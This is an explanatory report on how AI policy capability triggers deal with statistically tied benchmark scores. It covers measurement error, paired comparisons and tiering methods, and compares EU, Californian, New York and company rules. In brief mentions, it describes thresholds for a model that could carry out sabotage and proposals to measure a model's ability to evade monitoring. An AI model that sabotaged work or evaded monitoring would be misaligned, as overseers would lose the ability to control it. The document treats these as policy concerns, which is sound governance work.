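# How policy triggers should handle AI capability scores that are statistically tied

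## What is a capability trigger, and when are two scores tied?

A capability trigger is a rule that imposes a duty or restriction when a measured property of an AI model meets a stated condition. AI developers include such rules in their safety policies, and legislators include them in statutes. The property may be a test score, the amount of computing used in training, or the model's rank among its rivals. Test scores contain random error, so the data can fail to show which of two models with close scores is better, or which side of a threshold a model with a nearby score is on. Someone still has to decide whether the duty or restriction applies in these cases.

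### The parts of a trigger

A trigger has a measured quantity, a condition and a consequence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the governor's request, similarly defines a threshold as a decision rule that compares a quantity with a value and puts whoever exceeds the value under more scrutiny. Such rules are common in ordinary regulation. For example, the Federal Reserve supervises American banks more closely if they have $250 billion in assets, and a children's product may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead.

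In AI policy, a capability trigger is usually called an "if-then commitment". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a typical example: if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer will add security measures, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. The quantity is how much the model helps a novice, the condition is that the help is "meaningful", and the consequence is the added protections. Putting a number on "meaningful" is hard, and outsiders often cannot check the result. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies often rely on internal, proprietary tests.

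A condition can be a fixed threshold or a relative trigger. A fixed threshold is set in advance, such as a score of 80% or a given amount of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, often written in FLOP). A relative trigger depends on how a model compares with other models. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) restates the commitments that AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, which concern models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) quotes a definition from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, under which a frontier model "outperforms" all others that have been in wide deployment for at least 12 months. A relative trigger can also use compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) considers a rule that would cover any new model whose training compute is within a factor of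 ten of that of the largest existing model.

Whether a trigger uses "match" or "outperform" matters when two models share the top score, because both match the best score and neither outperforms it.

Most risks vary continuously, as the *California Report* notes, but a trigger's consequences are usually all or nothing. Under a threshold of 80%, a model at 79.9% and a model at 80.1% may be equally dangerous but subject to quite different duties. A tiny measurement error can therefore determine whether the consequences apply at all.

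### Why a benchmark score is an estimate

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a method for marking the answers. The score is commonly the share of tasks the model solved, so a model that solved 396 of 500 tasks would score 79.2%. This figure is exact for those 500 tasks but uncertain as a measure of the model's ability on other tasks.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes this precise by treating the questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool. The goal is to estimate the model's average score over the whole pool, and another draw of 500 questions would give a somewhat different estimate. Scores also vary between runs because a language model usually generates text with some randomness, so it may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Miller writes the score on question *i* as *s*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢ, where *x*ᵢ is the model's expected score on that question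 and *ε*ᵢ is the random deviation on that run. The variance of the overall score is then the variance of *x* plus the average variance of *ε*, all divided by the number of questions *n*.

The standard error is the typical size of the random error in an estimate. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* pass-or-fail tasks, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.792 and *n* = 500, that is 1.8 percentage points.

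A 95% confidence interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, here from about 75.6% to 82.8%. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that the 95% describes the method: if evaluators computed such intervals repeatedly, and their assumptions held, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. People often misread it as a 95% chance that this particular interval contains the true value.

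A rule can make the reported score itself the condition. Then 79.2% is below 80%, and there is nothing to estimate. Such a rule is coherent and gives everyone a definite answer, but it makes the duty depend on which 500 tasks happened to be in the test. If the purpose of the rule is to catch capable models, the error in the score still matters, however the rule is worded.

The 1.8 points are also probably too few, for several reasons:

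- Questions often come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage, and then each new question adds less information than the formula assumes. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after allowing for the groups and 0.44 without.
- Reported errors tend to run small in general. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If that held here, the real figure would lie between 3 and 4.5 points.
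- The standard formula needs a reasonably large test. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against relying on it with fewer than a few hundred questions.

### Exact ties, statistical ties and scores near a line

Two scores are exactly tied when the reported numbers are the same. Exact ties are more common than one might expect, since a test of 500 pass-or-fail tasks can produce only 501 different scores. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) reports that two entries shared first place at exactly 79.2% on a February 2026 leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks. Both entries ran the same model, Claude 4.5 Opus, inside different agent software. An exact tie means only that the reported scores match. The two systems may have solved different tasks, and they would probably score differently on a new set of 500.

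Two scores are statistically tied when the difference between them is too small for the data to show which is truly higher. Suppose a second model solves 390 of the 500 tasks, or 78.0%, against the first model's 396. Its standard error is also about 1.8 points. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, about 2.6 points. The gap is 1.2 points, less than half its standard error. By the usual convention, a gap is statistically significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which would happen by chance less than 5% of the time if the models were equally good. The lead here would have to be about 5.1 points, or 26 tasks, to be significant.

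Treating the scores as independent discards information, though, because both models attempted the same tasks. A paired comparison counts only the tasks that one model solved and the other failed, since the rest do not help to rank them. Suppose there are 40 such tasks. A six-task lead then means that the first model solved 23 of them and the second solved the other 17. The standard error of the gap is close to √40/500, about 1.26 points, which is half the earlier figure. The gap is still unresolved, because a fair coin tossed 40 times gives a split at least as uneven as 23 to 17 more than 40% of the time. To resolve it, the first model would have needed to solve about 27 of the 40 tasks.

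Pairing needs each model's result on each task. If two developers publish only their totals, an outsider can do only the cruder, unpaired calculation. Pairing improves precision because models tend to do badly on the same questions. Miller calls this gain "free", but its size varies. By his formula, pairing halves the variance of the estimated difference when the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5. In the 40-disagreement example, it cuts the variance by about three quarters.

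The remaining case is a tie between a score and a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 80%, the first model falls 0.8 points short, with a standard error of 1.8 points. The threshold has no sampling error, so the uncertainty is smaller than in the independent comparison of two models, but pairing can't reduce it further because there is no second set of answers. On a 500-task test, any score between roughly 76.5% and 83% is statistically tied with an 80% threshold.

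| Comparison | Gap (points) | Standard error | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79.2% against 78.0%, treated as independent | +1.2 | 2.6 | −3.9 to +6.3 |
| The same two models, paired, 40 disagreements | +1.2 | 1.26 | −1.3 to +3.7 |
| 79.2% against a fixed line at 80% | −0.8 | 1.8 | −4.4 to +2.8 |

Every interval in the table includes zero.

The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly as models are added, which raises the chance of a spurious winner. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models. Testing all six pairs at the usual 5% level produced at least one false difference in 19% of runs. He then compared six real models of similar ability on 1,497 shared questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before he corrected for the number of comparisons, and three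 did afterwards. One of those three narrowly missed significance under another defensible method. Whether two models are tied therefore depends partly on the analysis, so people can dispute the result if a rule doesn't specify which analysis to use.

### Overlap, equality and chains

Two scores can differ significantly even when their 95% confidence intervals overlap, so checking for overlap, the most common shortcut for spotting a tie, gives the wrong answer over a wide range of gaps. Suppose two independent scores have the same standard error *s*. Each interval extends 1.96*s* on either side of its score, so the intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 3.92*s*. But the standard error of the gap is √2 × *s*, or about 1.41*s*, so the difference is significant once the gap exceeds 1.96 times that, or about 2.77*s*. When the gap is between 2.77*s* and 3.92*s*, the difference is therefore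 significant even though the intervals overlap.

On a 500-task benchmark with *s* at 1.8 points, the zone covers gaps of about 5 to 7 points. A model at 82% has an interval from 78.6% to 85.4%, and a model at 76% has one from 72.3% to 79.7%. The intervals overlap by about a point, yet a gap this large would arise between equal models only about 2% of the time. A rule that used overlap to decide which models "match" the best one would count the weaker model as a match, even though the data show it is behind.

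The mistake is old and persistent. Greenland and colleagues list it among 25 misinterpretations of basic statistics, and *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* still warns authors and reviewers in those fields against it. Anyone who must judge by eye whether two scores differ can draw narrower intervals. In the simulations in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, checking whether 84% intervals overlapped came closest to reproducing the results of a 5% test.

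Greenland and colleagues offer two shortcuts for separate studies. If the 95% intervals do not overlap, the difference is significant, and if one interval contains the other study's estimate, it is not. The second shortcut does not hold for paired data. If the first model in the example had won the 40 disagreements by 27 to 13, its lead would be 2.8 points and significant, even though each model's score would be well inside the other's interval. It is safer to compute an interval for the difference itself.

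A second error is to read "no significant difference" as "no difference". The paired interval above runs from −1.3 to +3.7 points, so the data are compatible with the first model being slightly worse, or better by enough to matter under some rules. Smaller tests can miss larger differences. With 50 tasks instead of 500, and the scores treated as independent, two models near 79% would need to be about 16 points apart before the difference was significant. If a rule counted failing to find a difference as matching the frontier, more models would match it when developers tested less. A developer could also avoid a duty by testing less if the rule counted the same result as failing to exceed the frontier. Xu and colleagues group models into tiers and say that a tier represents an unresolved order, without asserting equal ability. Showing that two models are equal for practical purposes requires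 a stated equivalence margin, which is the largest true difference that can be ignored under the rule, and enough data to rule out anything bigger.

Model A can be statistically tied with model B, and B with C, even when A and C clearly differ. Suppose three models score 82%, 78% and 74% on separate sets of 500 tasks. Each 4-point gap is about one and a half standard errors, which is too small to separate the models, but the 8-point gap between the top and bottom models is three standard errors, which is enough. The six models that Mandujano Reyes compared show the same pattern. Neighbours in the ranking are at most 1.6 points apart, and the standard error of a paired difference is about 1.3, so every neighbouring pair is tied, but the first and last models are 5.3 points apart, or about four standard errors.

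Mathematicians call such an arrangement a semiorder. Statisticians sometimes display it by giving tied models a shared letter. Here the 82% model gets *a*, the 78% model gets *ab* and the 74% model gets *b*. Because the middle model is tied with both of the others, no division into tiers fits all the comparisons. Any line between the models separates a tied pair, and a single tier for all three includes a model that is demonstrably worse than the best.

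A relative trigger can therefore use "tied with a leading model" as a condition only if it specifies which model counts as the leader. Otherwise a model tied with the leader becomes a leader, the next model down ties with that one, and the duty can spread far down the table. The same problem arises with the rank intervals in Xu and colleagues, which give the range of positions a model could plausibly hold. At the 80% level, the two leaders' interval covers ranks 1 to 6, the fourth-placed entry's covers 2 to 13, and the interval for the pair in ninth and tenth covers 5 to 21. A model whose interval began at rank 7 would overlap with the ninth and tenth pair but not with the leaders. The method stops the chain by requiring all members of a tier to share at least one rank.

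## Which laws and company commitments depend on a score or a comparison?

The laws passed so far in the European Union, California and New York rely mainly on training compute, while AI companies' own policies rely on written descriptions of dangerous capabilities. Comparisons between models are rarer, appearing in the EU's definition of the most capable models, in company clauses about competitors, and in a November 2026 proposal to make developers wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one. None of these rules defines when two models are tied, and only the EU's guidelines give a figure for measurement error.

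### Laws that count training compute

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". They must assess and reduce the risks throughout the model's life and protect the model against cyberattack. Under Article 51, a model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", and the Act presumes that it does if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can change the figure as technology develops, but the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, an official copy of the law as of July 27, 2026, still shows 10²⁵.

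Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), a provider should estimate its compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission, giving the figure to two significant digits and describing how it made the estimate. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider should keep tracking the total, because later training also counts. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

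An exact tie is easy to decide because the presumption applies only above 10²⁵ operations, so a model at exactly 10²⁵ is not covered. Uncertain estimates are harder. Providers may use any method that they judge accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, and they should document their assumptions and the uncertainty. Whether they must notify still depends on the estimate. A provider with an honest estimate of 9 × 10²⁴ has no immediate duty to notify, even though the permitted margin allows for a true figure of 1.17 × 10²⁵.

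A provider above the line can try to rebut the presumption by arguing, with its notification, that its model does not match or exceed the most advanced ones. The Commission expects evidence such as actual or forecast benchmark results. The provider bears the burden of proof and must present arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. Its duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end from that point, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially. Showing that the model has good safeguards does not rebut the presumption, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of managing the risk and not as evidence that the model lacks it.

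Providers probably lose most statistical ties under this procedure. In the previous section, two models scored 79.2% and 78.0%, and the paired interval for the gap ran from −1.3 to +3.7 points. If the 78.0% model had used 2 × 10²⁵ operations, its provider could show only that the model might be slightly behind the leader. That hardly calls the presumption into question "manifestly", since the data are also compatible with the two models being equal.

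California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes by the developer. Frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new release and report serious safety incidents to the state. Those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also publish and follow a safety framework.

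SB 53 has no margin for error in the compute count, and no procedure for arguing that a model above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations is less capable than expected for its compute. It also covers developers that have started training a model and intend to exceed the threshold, so the law can apply to a developer before anyone knows the final total.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Later amendments brought its definitions close to California's. Like California's law, it sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and treats the compute total as a known number.

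The states' threshold of 10²⁶ operations is ten times the EU's, and some very capable models now fall below it. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on an essay by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. Such models would fall outside both states' definition of a frontier model, however well they scored.

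### Company policies that describe a dangerous capability

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026. It is a voluntary policy with four capability thresholds:

- **Known chemical or biological weapons.** The model can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background to make and use weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage.
- **Novel chemical or biological weapons.** The model can stand in for the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.
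- **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.** People rely on the model heavily enough, and it is capable enough, that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely.
- **Automated research.** The model can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as AI, energy or weapons development.

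None of these is a test score. Evaluators may use scores as evidence, but someone must then judge whether that evidence shows "significant" help or a "plausible" route to sabotage. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in great detail in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer ultimately decide whether the risk assessment is adequate.

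Anthropic's automated research threshold comes closest to being numerical. Anthropic will treat the threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. It will also treat the threshold as met if AI capabilities are progressing, or look set to progress, at double the baseline rate, and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase. The baseline is the higher of the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three generations of models.

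The rule's threshold depends on an estimated baseline, unlike a fixed score of 80% on a benchmark, and doubling the rate magnifies any error in that estimate. In Anthropic's example, compute and efficiency each normally increase threefold a year, which together make a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one, so the threshold is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. If the true baseline were eightfold, the threshold would be 64-fold, and if it were tenfold, 100-fold. An error of about 11% in the baseline therefore moves the threshold by more than 20%.

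Anthropic revised this threshold in April and July 2026, and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July revision, the threshold would not be met if AI tools sped up research but other factors slowed it down by as much, leaving overall progress no faster than before.

An earlier version of the policy had something close to a guard band, the safety margin between a threshold and the point at which a rule takes effect. It required a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the models Anthropic had tested and the danger level. Anthropic dropped the requirement in October 2024 because it did not think the science of evaluation was mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. The replacement put the burden on the developer to make an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold, but it did not specify a distance.

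The consequences of crossing a threshold have also become less automatic. Since version 3.0, released in February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models above the automated research threshold, for example, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even state-backed users will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not commit to meeting that standard unilaterally, but it promises an outside review if a risk report covers a model above that threshold and the public version omits important information.

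The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework used two capability levels, "High" and "Critical", in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model needed safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needed them during development. OpenAI set "indicative thresholds" on its automated tests, and a model that reached one might have crossed the real capability threshold. An internal safety group then used its judgement to decide whether it had, or asked for deeper testing. A score near the line therefore led to more scrutiny rather than an automatic decision.

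The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework come closer to a guard band. They describe "critical capability levels", above which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without new protections. Tests have a lower "alert threshold", intended to warn the company that a model may reach the critical level before the next round of testing. The margin between the threshold and the critical level mainly allows for progress between tests. It would also absorb some measurement error, but the framework does not give the margin's size or explain how to set it.

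These policies are voluntary, but California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they write and publish under it, which makes the thresholds in those frameworks enforceable. Anthropic keeps its SB 53 requirements in a separate compliance document, so a breach of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* is not necessarily a breach of the law.

### Comparisons with other models

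The EU AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities is the main relative trigger in current law. Article 3(64) defines them as capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced models. The training compute threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations only creates a presumption that a model meets this definition. The standard rises as the best models improve, and the Commission's guidelines confirm that the definition does not refer to a fixed level.

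The word "match" covers ties, but the wording does not name a benchmark, specify how many models count as the most advanced, or give an equivalence margin. Under the guidelines, the comparison is made at the time of notification. The test is whether a model is "amongst" the most advanced ones, which suggests a leading group rather than a single best model. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, a law firm's copy of the Act's explanatory text, says that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better after its release. A comparison made at notification may therefore need correcting later.

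A model can match the leaders with less than 10²⁵ operations. The guidelines do not require its provider to notify the Commission, because at present only crossing the compute threshold, or modifying a model that already has high-impact capabilities, triggers that duty. The Commission can still designate the model, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* reproduces. These include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, the amount of compute, benchmark results and the number of users. The annex does not weight the criteria and sets only one cut-off, presuming that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

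The same tied score can thus lead to different results above and below 10²⁵ operations. Above that threshold, the provider has to show that its model is not among the leaders, while below it the Commission has to decide that the model is equivalent to them. A provider whose model the Commission has designated must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment and must give new reasons.

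The guidelines have another relative rule, for companies that modify someone else's model. A company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original already had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. If the company doesn't know how much compute the original used and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk. None of the other rules described here has a clear default for missing information.

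Anthropic also compares new models with its own earlier ones. It publishes a separate risk analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. A new model that is statistically tied with an analysed one would not normally need a new analysis. Small gains over several releases can still add up to a significant one and trigger an analysis, because the rule compares each new model with those already analysed rather than simply with the previous release.

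Anthropic had earlier promised to write sabotage risk reports for all future frontier models "clearly exceeding" Claude Opus 4.5, according to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). Because of the word "clearly", a model that tied with Opus 4.5 would not require a report, but at least the reference point was fixed.

### When a rival is ahead, level or behind

Appendix A of Anthropic's policy makes some commitments depend on competitors. They concern "highly capable" models, meaning those above the automated research threshold. The appendix covers three situations:

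- **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has such a model, or is about to, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It will then require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and will delay development and release as needed to achieve this.
- **Competitors have strong safety measures.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make strong arguments for its safety. It will then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, again delaying if it has to.
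- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** Anthropic has strong evidence of a significantly better protection that it could adopt at similar or lower cost. It will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

The appendix has no separate rule for a tie. Once a rival has a highly capable model, or looks likely to have one soon, Anthropic is no longer bound by the commitment that applies when it leads. Whether it is tied or behind, it then has to delay only if all such rivals have strong safety measures and its own are weaker.

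The wording also lets Anthropic continue in most doubtful cases. The first commitment applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that it is ahead, and Anthropic can stop delaying once it no longer believes that it has a "significant lead". Suppose its model scores three points higher than a rival's on a relevant test, with a standard error of two points for the gap. The result suggests a lead but is hardly clear evidence of one, and the rival may have a better model that it has not released. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies and will have to use its "best judgment". It can still pause when the appendix does not require it to, and says it would strongly consider doing so.

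Another part of the policy covers decisions to go ahead partly because rivals already pose similar risks, based on what Anthropic calls a marginal risk analysis. If Anthropic relies on one when the industry's overall risk is high, its risk report must explain how its models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors, and how the comparison affected its decision. If the analysis played a major part, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. The policy does not specify how close two models must be for their risks to count as similar.

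OpenAI's April 2025 framework went further and allowed the company to lower its own requirements if another developer released a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm this rigorously, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The test was whether the rival's system reached a capability category, regardless of which company had the higher score. This would be hard to determine for a model close to the High threshold, especially as OpenAI would know less about a rival's model than about its own. Because the framework required rigorous confirmation, OpenAI had to keep its safeguards in place if it was in doubt, whereas under Anthropic's rule for leaders, the duty to delay does not apply when there is doubt.

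Google DeepMind's framework has a looser provision that the company's adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether others in the field adopt similar ones. This involves comparing safety practices rather than capability scores.

### The proposed waiting period

The newest proposals aim to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlines a possible US law with five elements, one of which is a "speed limit". The central provision, quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), would bar developers, for perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, from using "a frontier AI model with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could make this period substantially longer.

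Anthropic has started a shorter version as a voluntary experiment. For 14 days after training "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", the company will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable (terms quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). The delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

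The "significantly greater" version excludes small improvements, which the "advance the frontier" version includes. A model tied with the current best would meet neither condition. The proposal does not define "significantly", which could mean large enough to matter or statistically distinguishable. On a very large test, even a gain too small to matter can be statistically distinguishable.

It is also unclear which models the new one has to beat. If it is compared with models from the whole industry, a developer that had been behind could match the leader and immediately use its new model for research, even if that model were far better than anything the developer had before. For a rule meant to slow self-improvement, the developer's own earlier models are the more relevant comparison. They are also easier to test against, since the developer has access to all of them.

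Whether a new model triggers a policy can depend on which earlier model it is compared with. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Suppose a waiting period applied to any gain of at least eight points. If each model were compared with its immediate predecessor, the gains would be three and seven points, and neither would trigger a wait. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet were instead compared with the last model that had been through a wait, say Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its ten-point gain would trigger one.

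An index of this kind is one way to decide whether a model is much stronger. Kaplan (2026) wrote *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in response to a suggestion from OpenAI's chief scientist that labs adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Kaplan recommends tracking overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. 凤凰网 reports that he thinks these measures could work alongside Amodei's waiting period. Even with an agreed index, a law would have to specify how many points make a model significantly better and what happens when the error in the scores is larger than the gap between them.

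The definition strongly affects how much delay the rule would cause. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that a 60 to 90 day wait would push back full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. The estimate is highly uncertain and assumes that the wait applies to every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous. If it applied only to large improvements, the delay would be shorter. Häggström, who considers the 14-day trial badly inadequate, makes a simpler calculation in which six more generations of Claude, each with a 14-day wait, give a total of 84 days. If Anthropic decided that two of the six had only tied with the frontier, the total would be 56 days.

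Amodei also wants the government to be able to block the training or release of models that pose an unacceptable risk, through a defined process that avoids arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports the power but expects contested judgement calls to be unavoidable, given the current state of risk assessment. Other parts of the programme don't depend on how capable a model is compared with its rivals. For example, Amodei wants every frontier company to give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, a step he says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also supports.

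### The rules side by side

| Rule and status | Quantity | Condition | Consequence | Treatment of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, presumption (in force) | Training compute | More than 10²⁵ operations | Notification and systemic-risk duties | Estimates may be off by 30%; provider must rebut the presumption |
| EU AI Act, high-impact capabilities (in force) | Capabilities, judged by benchmarks and other indicators | Match or exceed the most advanced models | Systemic-risk duties | No definition of a match; Commission can designate models below the compute line |
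| EU guidelines on modified models | Compute used for the modification | More than a third of the original model's compute | Modifier takes on a provider's duties | If the original figure is unknown, a third of the legal threshold applies |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Training compute; revenue for some duties | More than 10²⁶ operations | Transparency and incident reports; safety framework for large developers | No margin for error; planned compute counts |
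| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Training compute; revenue for the main duties | More than 10²⁶ operations | Safety framework and incident reports | No margin for error |
| Anthropic policy 3.4, capability thresholds (voluntary) | Evidence of dangerous capability | Model meets a written description | Planned safeguards; stronger recommendations for the industry | Company judgement; no numerical buffer |
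| Anthropic policy 3.4, new risk analysis (voluntary) | Capability compared with its own analysed models | "Significantly more capable" | Separate published analysis | "Significantly" undefined; a tie needs no new analysis |
| Anthropic policy 3.4, lead over competitors (voluntary) | Expected progress of rivals | Clear evidence that no rival will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until there is a strong safety argument | Best judgement; doubt about the lead means no required delay |
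| OpenAI framework, April 2025 version (voluntary) | Test results and expert assessment | High or Critical capability | Safeguards before release or during development | Scores prompt further review; an internal group assesses the result |
| OpenAI framework, April 2025 version, rival's release (voluntary) | Rival's capability and safeguards | High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own requirements | Requires rigorous confirmation; doubt keeps safeguards in place |
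| Google DeepMind framework, 2025 versions (voluntary) | Test results | Alert threshold, set below the critical level | Further assessment and a response plan | Early warning margin of unstated size |
| Amodei's waiting period (proposal) | Capability of a new model | "Significantly greater" capabilities | 60 to 90 days without use in improving future models | Not defined |
| Anthropic's waiting period (voluntary trial) | Capability of a new model | Advances the frontier | 14 days without such use | Not defined |

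## How often are the leading models tied?

Ties at the top are common. Xu and colleagues examined 14 leaderboards and found that the data were not enough to identify a best model on 12 of them. Clear gaps are also common, mostly between successive generations of models, and occasionally one model leads all others by a wide margin.

### Re-ranking the models on resampled tasks

The obvious way to check a first place is to write another 500 tasks, run every model on them and see whether the order holds. That is expensive, so statisticians often use a bootstrap instead, which means drawing new tests at random from the tasks they already have. Xu and colleagues applied a version of this to SWE-bench Verified as it stood on February 27, 2026, with 173 entries and 500 tasks:

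1. They put the results in a table with a row for each task and a column for each entry.
2. They drew 268 tasks at random, allowing the same task to come up more than once. (The number is 500 to the power 0.9, rounded down.)
3. They scored every entry on the drawn tasks and ranked them. All entries face the same tasks in each draw, so the comparison is paired.
4. They repeated this 5,000 times and recorded how often each entry finished in each position.
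5. For each entry, they cut off the best and worst 10% of its finishing positions. What remains is its 80% rank interval.
6. They worked down the leaderboard to form tiers. An entry joins the current tier if at least one position lies in its rank interval and in those of all the tier's existing members. Otherwise it starts a new tier.

Exact ties are common in draws of only 268 tasks. Tied entries split the positions they occupy equally, so two entries tied for first each get half a first place and half a second. This keeps an arbitrary tiebreak, such as alphabetical order, from affecting the probabilities.

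The two leaders, both at 79.2%, finished first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws. The third entry, at 78.8%, finished first in 26.4%, and all the others shared the remaining 14%. The leaders' advantage of two tasks in 500 therefore made them finish first only slightly more often than the third entry. These percentages estimate how often each entry would win on a redrawn test, not the chance that it is truly the best.

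The top tier holds 13 entries, all of whose intervals include sixth place. That number depends on the choice of an 80% interval. At 90% the tier grows to 15 entries, at 95% to 24 and at 99% to 29, so a regulator who insisted on the conventional 95% would face nearly twice as many joint leaders. (What a rule should then do with them is a separate question.)

The thirteen entries also represent fewer than thirteen models, since three of the top seven run Claude 4.5 Opus in different agent software. On a sister leaderboard, SWE-bench Bash-only, every model runs in the same simple software, and 6 of the 41 entries are in the top tier. That count is probably a better guide to how many models were tied in early 2026.

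### Why an ordinary bootstrap fails at ties

An ordinary bootstrap would draw 500 tasks with replacement from the original 500. Suppose two models are equally good, but one happens to lead by one standard error of the gap. On fresh tests, each would win half the time. But the leader wins about 84% of the bootstrap draws, because they come from a set of tasks on which it is already ahead. A larger benchmark does not fix this, because the lucky lead and the noise in the draws shrink at the same rate.

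Drawing fewer tasks makes each draw noisier but does not change the observed lead. If each draw is a small enough fraction of a large benchmark, the noise far exceeds any lead due to luck, and equally able models come first equally often. Real differences still show, because even these smaller draws contain enough tasks to detect them. Xu and colleagues prove this in the limit as the number of tasks grows, for models that fall into groups of exactly equal ability with real gaps between the groups.

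With 500 tasks, the method only partly fixes the problem. A draw of 268 tasks has about 1.37 times the noise of a draw of 500, so the lucky leader above would still win about 77% of the time. The extra noise also makes the method slower to separate models that really do differ. Xu and colleagues know of no universally applicable way to choose the size of the draw, though their score corrections stayed stable when they varied it from 12 tasks to 268.

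Bootstrap rank intervals are a poor way to find out whether models are tied, because they fail mainly when there are ties. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) tested them on simulated leaderboards with known true ranks. The intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time when no models were tied, but only 66% of the time when some were.

Xu and colleagues worked from answers that developers had already submitted, so their intervals do not include the variation from running a model again. Including it would probably increase the number of ties.

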